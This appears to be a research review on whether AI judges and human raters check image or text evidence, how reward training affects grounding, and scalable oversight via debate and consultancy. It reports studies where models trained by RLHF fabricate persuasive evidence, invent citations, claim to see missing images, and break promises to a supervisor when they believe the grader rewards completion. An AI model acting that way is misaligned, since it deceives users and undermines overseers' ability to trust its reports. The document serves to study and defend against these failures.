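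On both benchmarks, BIRCH improved every judge tested, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 65.3% to 75.1%. Weaker models gained less, presumably because they made poorer corrections. The method roughly doubles the time a judgement takes.

A simpler version, in which the judge answers the question and uses its own answer as the reference, did not work as well. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on the pairs where people chose the less informative answer, but lowered it on the rest, because the judge rejected true details that its own short answer had left out. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. So examples like the park bench, where the judge knew the correct answer but chose the wrong one, don't account for most of the errors, or at least knowing the answer is not enough to avoid them.

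With BIRCH, GPT-4o agreed with people in 45.3% of the pairs where they chose the less informative answer, a large improvement but below the 50% expected by chance. It still chose the more informative answer in about 79% of pairs, hardly less than before, but when it chose the less informative one, people had made the same choice much more often than before. In one remaining failure, a chart showed 5,200 million likes, one answer said 5.2 million, and the judge copied the wrong figure into its anchor.

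The most useful result here for the question about people is that a judge that had to check each claim against the image reached 75.8%, while the rule of always choosing the more informative answer reached only 68%. When people passed over the more informative answer, they seem to have done so at least sometimes because of what was in the image. The researchers' corrections to the labels probably enlarge this effect, since those corrections favoured accuracy.

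### Newer judges and single errors

The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer ones, always with the image: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took sound answers to 600 questions about images and made copies that each contained a deliberate error, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador. People checked that each error was real and should lower the score.

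When a judge graded one answer at a time, it gave the flawed copy the same score as the original in 25% to 48% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. When it compared the two side by side, it failed to pick the original in 12% to 23% of cases. The failure rates above 50% in the paper's abstract are for judging generated images, not text. Errors about what the picture directly showed were among the hardest to catch when the judge graded answers one at a time.

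The single-answer figures may overstate how often the judges notice errors. Khan and colleagues also made harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which should not change the score, but the judges changed it in at least half of these cases. With the plainest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the score after 68% of the real errors and 57% of the harmless edits. For some combinations of judge and prompt, the two rates were practically the same. These rates count any change in the score, up or down, so in many cases where a judge appears to have noticed an error, any change of wording might have moved the score.

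The comparisons don't have this problem, because the judge has to pick the right answer. These judges choose correctly in roughly four out of five pairs or more, even though GPT-4o was easily misled. The newer models are better, but the tasks also differ. In most of Khan and colleagues' pairs, the two answers are nearly identical apart from the error, so neither is much more informative than the other. A judge may notice an error when nothing else separates two answers, but still prefer the false answer when it is more informative. Responses in training data usually differ in many ways at once, so the harder case is more typical.

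A second model read the Gemini judge's written justifications and found that some mentioned an error that the verdict did not reflect. This happened more often with single scores than with comparisons. These cases changed the totals only marginally, so most of the errors missing from the verdicts were also missing from the justifications.

### Images that should not matter

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can ignore an image, rather than whether they use it too little. Thirteen VLMs labelled a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" as figurative or literal in each of 200 sentences, using a four-step scale. The answer depends only on the sentence. The models labelled the sentences with no image, with an image of the correct reading and with an image of the opposite reading, and were told to disregard any image.

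Adding the image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading image changed 19.4%. A control that kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. The changes did not follow what the images showed, because when a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the misleading one. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% throughout.

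A judge with an image reliance score near zero may not be ignoring the image, although Zou and colleagues describe their judges as nearly blind to it. Omar and colleagues found judges whose answers changed in a fifth of cases while their agreement with people hardly moved, because gains and losses cancelled out. The image might likewise change many of a low-scoring judge's verdicts without improving them overall. A high rate of change would not prove that a judge uses the image well, either. Swap tests like those used on explanations would address both problems.

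Both images in the study were related to the phrase, so we don't know what effect a wholly irrelevant one would have. Each annotator also saw each sentence only once, so the study couldn't measure how often a person's label would change under the same conditions.

### A score that leaves out the image on purpose

Some measures of rationale quality withhold the image. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the reasoning that VLMs write before an answer contains enough information to support it. They gave a language model judge the question and the reasoning, without the image or the correct answer, and had it answer the question. They called the reasoning *sufficient* if the judge answered correctly. On most benchmarks, the judge was right about as often as the VLM that had written the reasoning, and human evaluators largely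 agreed with the judge.

Sufficiency is a reasonable measure of whether a rationale is complete and leads to its conclusion, but it doesn't measure whether the rationale is grounded in the evidence. Both of the X-ray rationales from the beginning would get full marks, because each makes it obvious that the answer is fluid. The judge's accuracy also closely matches the model's, as one would expect if the judge mostly read off the conclusion the reasoning was heading for. A developer who used sufficiency as a reward would in effect be training on ratings made without seeing the evidence.

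In the same paper, Sammani and colleagues found that asking models to reason at length often made them less accurate on questions that needed perception more than reasoning. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of InternVL-3.5-4B from 66% to 52% and that of Molmo2-4B from 73% to 64%. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 and slightly helped Qwen3-VL-8B. They also deleted the image from the models' memory partway through the reasoning. After about 200 tokens, or word fragments, this had almost no effect on the answer. The later text can still be grounded, since the model may already have taken what it needed from the image. But for some models, longer explanations of a photograph come with less accurate answers, and a judge that rewards detail would favour those explanations.

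### Do good answers simply read well?

Nearly everything these audits found about human raters could be true even if the raters checked the image. A model that sees an image clearly can report more of it, so accurate answers tend to be detailed and specific. The answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge came from models as different in ability as GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and a stronger model will often write the more accurate and more detailed answer. Raters who checked every claim against the image would therefore choose the more detailed answer most of the time. The rubric that Zou and colleagues describe includes depth and detail as well as accuracy, so raters who gave weight to detail were following instructions.

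The worrying explanation is that raters glance at the image or ignore it, then choose the answer that reads better. This would produce much the same labels, including a preference for the richer answer in two-thirds of pairs. Neither the 68% nor the small image reliance scores are evidence for one explanation over the other.

I lean towards a mixture because there is evidence against each simple explanation. People passed over the more informative answer in about a third of pairs, and a judge that checked the image could predict some of those choices, so they were not just rewarding rich text. But Si and colleagues found that people often accept a wrong explanation even with the evidence beside it, and the 27 flags suggest that annotators can be swayed by confident detail. A cheap way to narrow this down would be to hide the images from the same benchmark pairs and ask new annotators to choose.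 If their choices matched the original ones almost as well as those of a second group who could see the images, the images contributed little to the original labels.

The innocent explanation, however, does not rule out a problem in training. Even if every rater checked every image and the true answer was usually the richer one, a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to reward richness, because richness is easier to detect than truth. Li and colleagues' models did learn text-only cues, even though they had the images throughout. The reward model would then score well on new pairs from the same source, so the developer could not detect the problem from that score. According to the theory, the link between rich text and true text may also break once training pushes a model towards richer text.

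## What training does to grounding

A score that favours detailed text over accurate text does little harm until a model trains on it. The ideal experiment would compare identical models, one trained on blind judgements and the other on sighted judgements. Training experiments so far cover only parts of this comparison.

### Approval without accuracy

The best-known result comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A second model of similar size wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

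The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena users, who compare answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed a problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way.

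People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage on screen but only three minutes to decide, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how their judgements changed, in percentage points for approval and in per cent for the other columns.

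| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, readers ended up less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become lazier.

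The arguments were more convincing after training. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented a quotation full of economic statistics. One reader, who could have checked the quotation against the passage on the same screen, gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

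### The reward model never received the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this result. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

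Chandna and colleagues regard both as bugs that any careful developer would fix. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either. A table in the original paper's appendix shows that the reward models' inputs didn't include a passage, but the paper never discusses the omission.

The experiment supports much weaker conclusions about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared to. It is in one way more relevant to raters who can't see the evidence, because the reward models could score only the question and the text, as in the theory of blind raters. But the model being trained also lacked most of the evidence, so training could make its ungrounded arguments more persuasive but could not make them much less grounded.

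Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy was close to chance.

The researchers report that reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had disappeared even in this last run. That definition seems too narrow, because if reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model must be earning it with something other than correct answers. The researchers didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the new arguments more convincing.

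The large gain in accuracy can't be credited to the reward model's access to the passage alone, since access was restored to both models at once. A direct test of the worry would train a model that has the full passage on scores from a reward model that doesn't, but that run is missing.

Ordinary released models also invent support more often after post-training (instruction tuning and preference training). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models from three families on questions about US case law, computing-related science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% in post-trained models. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models. The effect of asking was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models,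 or 41.5 points with three more models included.

Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. A rater who never looks up a source could easily do the same. But the study had also registered a prediction that fabrication would rise most on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that was only following the instruction to cite sources would behave much the same. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

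### Rewarding only the answer

Ungrounded rationales can also persist through training in which nobody rates the explanations. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained four small VLMs to decide whether an image is persuasive for a given message, using people's ratings of the images as the correct answers. Untrained models tended to use a shortcut. For the message "Make coffee at home", one called an image persuasive, citing the coffee machine in it, although people had found the image unpersuasive.

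The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate rationales that larger VLMs had written when given the image and the correct answer.

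A judge based on GPT-6 Astra then checked each rationale against its image. It approved 61.5% of the untrained models' rationales, 67.6% after the answer-only reward and 79.3% after training on rationales. Lee and colleagues call this measure groundedness, but it is closer to how accurately a rationale describes the image. Rewarding answers alone therefore did not make rationales less accurate on average, but about a third still contained unsupported claims. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the judge was stricter than human annotators.

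The researchers also edited each image to weaken the evidence that the rationale cited, and recorded whether the model became less confident in its answer. Both kinds of training made the models less sensitive to these edits on average, so the answers depended less reliably on what the rationales described, even though the rationales had become better descriptions of the images. Annotators judged that only 75% of the edits had shifted the image's persuasiveness as intended.

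These results come from a version of GRPO that updated the model only on the words of the answer, so the rationales changed only as a side effect. Another version also reinforced the rationale whenever the answer was correct, which is the more obvious way for answer-only rewards to spread ungrounded text. This version had lower accuracy on three of the four models and mostly shifted them further towards calling images persuasive. Lee and colleagues suspect that it strengthened the models' existing bias, because a response that followed the bias earned the full reward whenever the image was persuasive. They did not measure the accuracy of this version's rationales.

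Any effect of human preference has to be measured against this baseline, and Wen and colleagues made a version of this comparison. They trained additional models with a reward only for correct answers or, for programs, for passing every test. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and readers often chose "unsure". Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't make the arguments more persuasive, but training with the reward models did. Those reward models were trained on human judgements but weren't given the passages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what people prefer from the effect of what the reward models couldn't check.

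### Rewarding a model for reporting a missing image

Developers can also reward models for admitting that they can't complete a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier reasoning models would make up answers when a user asked about an image that wasn't there. To reduce this, OpenAI removed important content from some training requests and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for saying that it could not complete them. It also rewarded such admissions when coding tasks were impossible or tools returned errors.

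OpenAI then tested gpt-5-thinking on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. It classified 9% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many other ways, but such a large drop in the behaviour OpenAI trained against is probably due mostly to that training.

Later tests by outside researchers found much higher mirage rates, 81% for GPT-5.1 on Phantom-0 and 97% for GPT-5.4 in tests by Miah and colleagues. The gap between these rates and 9% could have several causes.

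CharXiv without its charts closely resembles the training, in which OpenAI also removed images from requests, so the model may have learned to report a missing chart without learning to check for an image in general. Prompts matter too. The instruction to rely on visual evidence raised mirage rates on Phantom-0, possibly because a model trained to follow instructions treats it as confirmation that there is an image. GPT-5.4 also caught most unsuitable images when asked to classify them first.

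The scoring also differs. The Phantom-0 rate counts every failure to flag a problem, whereas OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. A model that never noticed the missing image might not count as deceptive under that definition, though the 87% for o3 suggests that OpenAI's classifier was not especially lenient. OpenAI also tested one reasoning model, while the outside tests used later versions. Running both sets of questions through both scoring methods on one model would show which of these differences matters most.

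The CharXiv test also can't show whether a model claims charts are missing when they aren't. Every chart is missing, so a model that always claimed it couldn't see a chart would score a perfect 0%. A fair test needs to include questions with their charts in place.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes largely the same approach to safety as the original card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often deceptive behaviour would occur in conversations that resemble real traffic. The estimate helps judge overall harm, but it can't replace a test with the images removed. Most images in ordinary traffic do arrive, so the overall rate could be very low even if the model described every missing one.

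The same card shows that a related skill got worse. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for further information much less than GPT-5.2 did, and OpenAI lists this as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. A model that doesn't ask about a missing symptom may not ask for a missing scan either, although OpenAI doesn't make that connection in the card.

### Rewarding use of the image

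A model that admits an image is missing may not use one when given it. The simplest way to encourage a model to use images is to train it on questions whose answers are hard to guess. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions that open models rarely answered correctly without the image. The training used GRPO and rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. The researchers trained four versions, one for each way of phrasing the questions.

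On new questions of the same kinds, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, the untrained model scored 40.9% and the best of the four versions scored 58.4%. This suggests that answer-only rewards can improve the use of images if the prior seldom earns the reward. But accuracy with the image can also rise because a model formats its answers or reasons better, and the researchers acknowledge that formatting may explain part of the gain on familiar kinds of question. Testing whether the model relies less on text would require swapping or removing the images after training.

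*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes dependence on the image part of the reward itself. The method resembles the masking tests with a control region, except that it runs during training. Let $y$ be the model's answer to question $q$ about image $e$, and let $\Omega$ be a region of the image. The method replaces the model's internal representation of that region with an average of its surroundings and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

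$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid q, e) - \log \pi(y \mid q, e_{\setminus \Omega})$$

It computes this for a region that probably contains the evidence and for several other regions of the same size. The margin $m$, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive if hiding the evidence region hurts the answer more than hiding the others does. The reward is then

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \cdot g(m) + 0.1\,m$$

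where $g(m)$ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the margin grows. A correct answer therefore earns most of its reward only if it depends on the right part of the image.

In one example, the model twice gave the correct answer "4" when asked how many wheels a vehicle had. One response assumed that a car has two wheels in front and two behind, while the other found one in front, two at the rear and a spare. A reward for correctness alone would be the same for both, but this reward was about seven times higher for the second response.

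The researchers compared the two kinds of reward on Qwen3.5-9B, with the same training data and number of steps. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 62.5% before training, 61.2% after training with the correctness-only reward and 73.8% with the evidence reward. About a third of the difference between the two rewards comes from a single benchmark, MMMU, where correctness-only training cut accuracy from 66.2% to 36.0%. So part of the evidence reward's benefit is that it avoided damage caused by correctness-only training. Correctness-only training did help with some visual tasks. On CountBench, which tests counting, it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 89.9%, while the evidence reward raised it to 93.9%.

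The evidence reward depends on boxes that people had drawn around objects in the training photographs. When the researchers used a random object's box instead, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. Nobody had to draw new boxes for each question, which limits the labeling work, but a dataset of X-rays would need its own boxes.

Rewarding sensitivity to the image in general seems to be less reliable. The existing method PAPO, which compares a model's behaviour on an image and on a corrupted copy, did well on an older model. But when Qwen3.5-9B was trained with PAPO, it fell into repetitive loops and its average accuracy dropped to 41.1%.

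The trained model also became more likely to decline to answer. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank placeholder instead of an image, such as one that asks whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose the sensible answer, while the trained one replied that it could not tell from the image. The paper presents this as the intended behaviour, but the question can be answered without an image. A model should report that the image is blank, then answer and say that the answer comes from general knowledge. Average accuracy on questions without any image hardly changed (−0.27 points), so the habit seems limited to questions that come with an image or a placeholder.

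The most instructive result for explanations came from a failed variant of the reward, which averaged dependence on the evidence region over the whole written reasoning rather than measuring it only for the final answer. The model could raise the average by leaving out connecting words, which depend little on any part of the image. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. The researchers therefore made the answer-only version their default, so the best evidence-based reward in the study does not directly measure whether rationales are grounded.

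### Models that follow the grader

All these methods assume a model learns the behaviour that earned the reward. It might instead learn to work out what the grader wants, and behave differently when it expects a different grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

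The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leadership that values honesty. For the other, the documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

Late in training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. The grader's preferences also increasingly affected the models' choices of coding style, where there was no moral conflict. When the documents put two parties other than the grader in conflict, the models' tendency to side with one of them changed much less over training.

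The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had learned from any of the documents. The largest change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest. That could be good for oversight, because it suggests that models will behave better if they expect graders to reward good behavior, but it is less reassuring about cases where they expect no check.

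The study tested promises and coding style, and its models had learned from capabilities training. Because it didn't test explanations of images or passages, or train models on human preferences about rationales, it can't show that a model trained on those preferences would neglect an X-ray. Training could also teach a model to write ungrounded rationales by making high-scoring text more likely, even if the model had no idea of a grader.

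But researchers could easily adapt Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of a VLM that graders compare every explanation with the image, and another that graders read only the text. They would then ask both copies the same questions and swap the images. If the second copy's explanations followed the images less closely, a swap test would overestimate how closely a model's explanations follow the image in ordinary use when the model recognised that it was being tested.

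## Giving evaluators a way to reach the evidence

A rater can check a claim about a simple photograph in seconds. Each story in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment would take about 15 minutes, and a large codebase or the records of a clinical trial could take weeks. As models work on longer and more technical material, more raters will be blind evaluators in practice, because they will lack the time or training to read the evidence in front of them.

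Better models won't necessarily close this gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier findings that larger models write output that is harder to criticise, though they also become better critics. It also describes a study of four oversight games in which overseers succeeded less often when overseeing stronger systems, whatever method they used.

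*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising systems that know more or can do more than their evaluators. To test these methods, researchers often create the gap artificially by giving an AI model a passage or image and hiding it from the judge. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often the judge finds it. Hiding the evidence imitates a lack of time better than a lack of expertise, because a judge who is shown a line of a short story will understand it.

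### Ninety seconds with a story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the set of long passages and questions that Wen and colleagues used. In two early experiments, the judges could open the passage but had little time to read it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long, with up to three snippets of the story as support. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding snippets for both answers raised accuracy to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%.

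The same group then added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also read an argument for each answer, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there were only 16 judges.

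### Debate and consultancy with the story hidden

Later experiments hid the story from the judge completely. In *debate*, two experts who have the story argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. In both, the experts can quote the story, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.

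Consultancy is closer to how most people use AI models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. A rater who reads a rationale without seeing the X-ray is in the same position. Comparing two rationales for the same answer doesn't help much, since neither argues against the other.

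*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the experts, mostly students from a university debate team, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and both people and AI models as judges. The figures are percentages of correct judgements.

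| Study | Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

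(In the first two rows, "about 50" reflects how likely the judges themselves thought each answer was at the start, and 92.5 is an estimate. The 89 comes from earlier readers of the same kind of question.)

Debate beat consultancy by at least ten points in three of the four comparisons. The exception seems to be due to GPT-4 being bad at lying. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy may look safer with GPT-4 than it will with a model that lies better.

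Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes, about 25 each in consultancy and debate with human experts. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, but the most common problem, found in 46% of the debate mistakes, was that the honest debater failed to present important evidence. A debate judge therefore relies on the honest debater to find and quote the decisive passage.

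Human judges' confidence was a useful signal of their accuracy in debate. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgements with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%. A developer with enough labels to discard the uncertain ones would get cleaner training data, but with fewer hard cases.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with four AI judges on three tasks that hid an article from the judge. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the article.

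Half the consultants in these studies argued for the wrong answer, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a mostly accurate model. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right for 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was still higher than in the equivalent form of debate, because a judge who accepted everything this consultant said would score 88%. In debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

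Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between the two for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable and the second only withholds a reward.

### How much of the benefit comes from quotations

Khan and colleagues tested the quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments mainly helped the expert arguing for the wrong answer. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with people, and suggests that much of debate's success when the judge can't read the passage comes from showing the judge a small part of the evidence.

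A judge may see very little of the evidence, but needs to see some. In the human debates, the experts revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about a thousand characters. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence, because without it an expert could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Kenton and colleagues doubt that a tool for verifying evidence will be realistic when people oversee much more capable systems.

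Software that compares quotations with the passage can catch one kind of deception. It would have flagged the invented statistics that convinced one of Wen and colleagues' readers. But the judge must still act on the flag, and some of Khan and colleagues' AI judges believed quotations marked as unverified.

Exact quotations can also support a false answer. One question in the two-turn study asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The second answer is wrong because the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is absent. Similarly, a rater can check a rationale that says an X-ray has no fracture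 only by looking at all the bones.

### Selecting arguments that a blind judge likes

Khan and colleagues also tested a mild form of optimisation. Experts wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a preference model that did not have the story picked the most persuasive one. This resembles using a reward model to select rationales without giving it the evidence.

In consultancy, where one expert argued alone, selection by a model that couldn't check anything helped consultants with the wrong answer more, so judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. In debate, where an opponent could reply, the selection helped the debater with the right answer more, so judges became more accurate.

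I would not expect selecting for persuasive debaters to help without verified quotations. The more persuasive debaters quoted more verified text, so selecting them may have worked by giving the judge more evidence. The effect also seems to vary between tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly, and that choosing the best of four arguments made no clear difference.

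*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters, again with a judge that could not see the text. It compared debate with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a separate argument for each answer and neither side replies to the other. The judge was right on 82.5% of the easier questions with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's improvement over a single consultant therefore came from hearing a case for both answers. Judges did equally well when the debate lasted only one turn.

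This suggests a simple change to how developers collect ratings of rationales. They could show raters one rationale for fluid and one for a healthy chest, instead of two for fluid. The change would need testing, because Si and colleagues found that showing people explanations for both sides made them less accurate in cases where the single explanation had been right.

### Sighted debaters and a text-only judge

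Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, extended debate to images. Four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks. Whenever two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer for two rounds before a judge, a language model that could not process images. The judge received only the arguments and each debater's own description of the picture, with no verified quotations.

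The baseline below is each model's accuracy on the questions where it disagreed with another model. The other rows give the percentage of those questions that the judge ultimately answered correctly.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo-D | Molmo-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.0 | 45.2 | 37.7 | 30.7 |
| Consultancy | 59.9 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| Debate | 60.5 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

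Choosing between the two debaters at random would score roughly 42%, the average of the four baselines, so the debates helped the judge choose. But the weaker models' large gains come partly from letting a stronger model's answer win. Trusting Qwen2.5-VL in every dispute it took part in would score 55.0%, only 5.5 points below debate. The main results also don't report how often the judge could answer from the question alone. One of the three benchmarks was MMMU, where Madaan and colleagues' models beat chance even with the wrong image.

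In Adhikari and Lapata's preprint *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the judge was instructed to score each premise for relevance, common sense and detail, and to check that it was consistent with the debater's own description. The first three criteria are all aspects of plausibility. The consistency check can catch a model that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistently wrong about the picture. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

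Still, debate reduced the advantage of being persuasive. In consultancy, three of the four models convinced the judge much more often than they were right, whereas in debate a model's win rate roughly matched its accuracy. Results were worse when the debaters differed greatly in accuracy.

A bigger problem is that two models debate only if they disagree, and models with the same prior tend to make the same mistakes. If both assign a high prior to fluid in a 79-year-old with heart failure, both may report it for the rare patient who has none, and no debate takes place. Assigning one model to argue for the other answer would guarantee a debate, but that model might have to defend a claim it would not otherwise have made.

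In the preprint, Adhikari and Lapata also trained VLMs on the blind judge's written reasons and tested them on a benchmark not used in the training. Reasons from debates raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1%, while those from consultancies lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy. Training on text by a judge that never saw the images can therefore improve answers about images, if the judge was given arguments by models that had seen them. It is unknown whether the trained models' rationales depended more on the image, because nobody tested them with swapped images.

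### When a critic helps

A critic is only useful if the judge checks what it says. Elasky and colleagues studied this with programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full but was less able to solve. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic.

In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points and cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge relied on the critic's opinion and checked far less itself. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds of argument were not worth running.

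These were AI judges, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Among those with mainstream views who started out wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy increased confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

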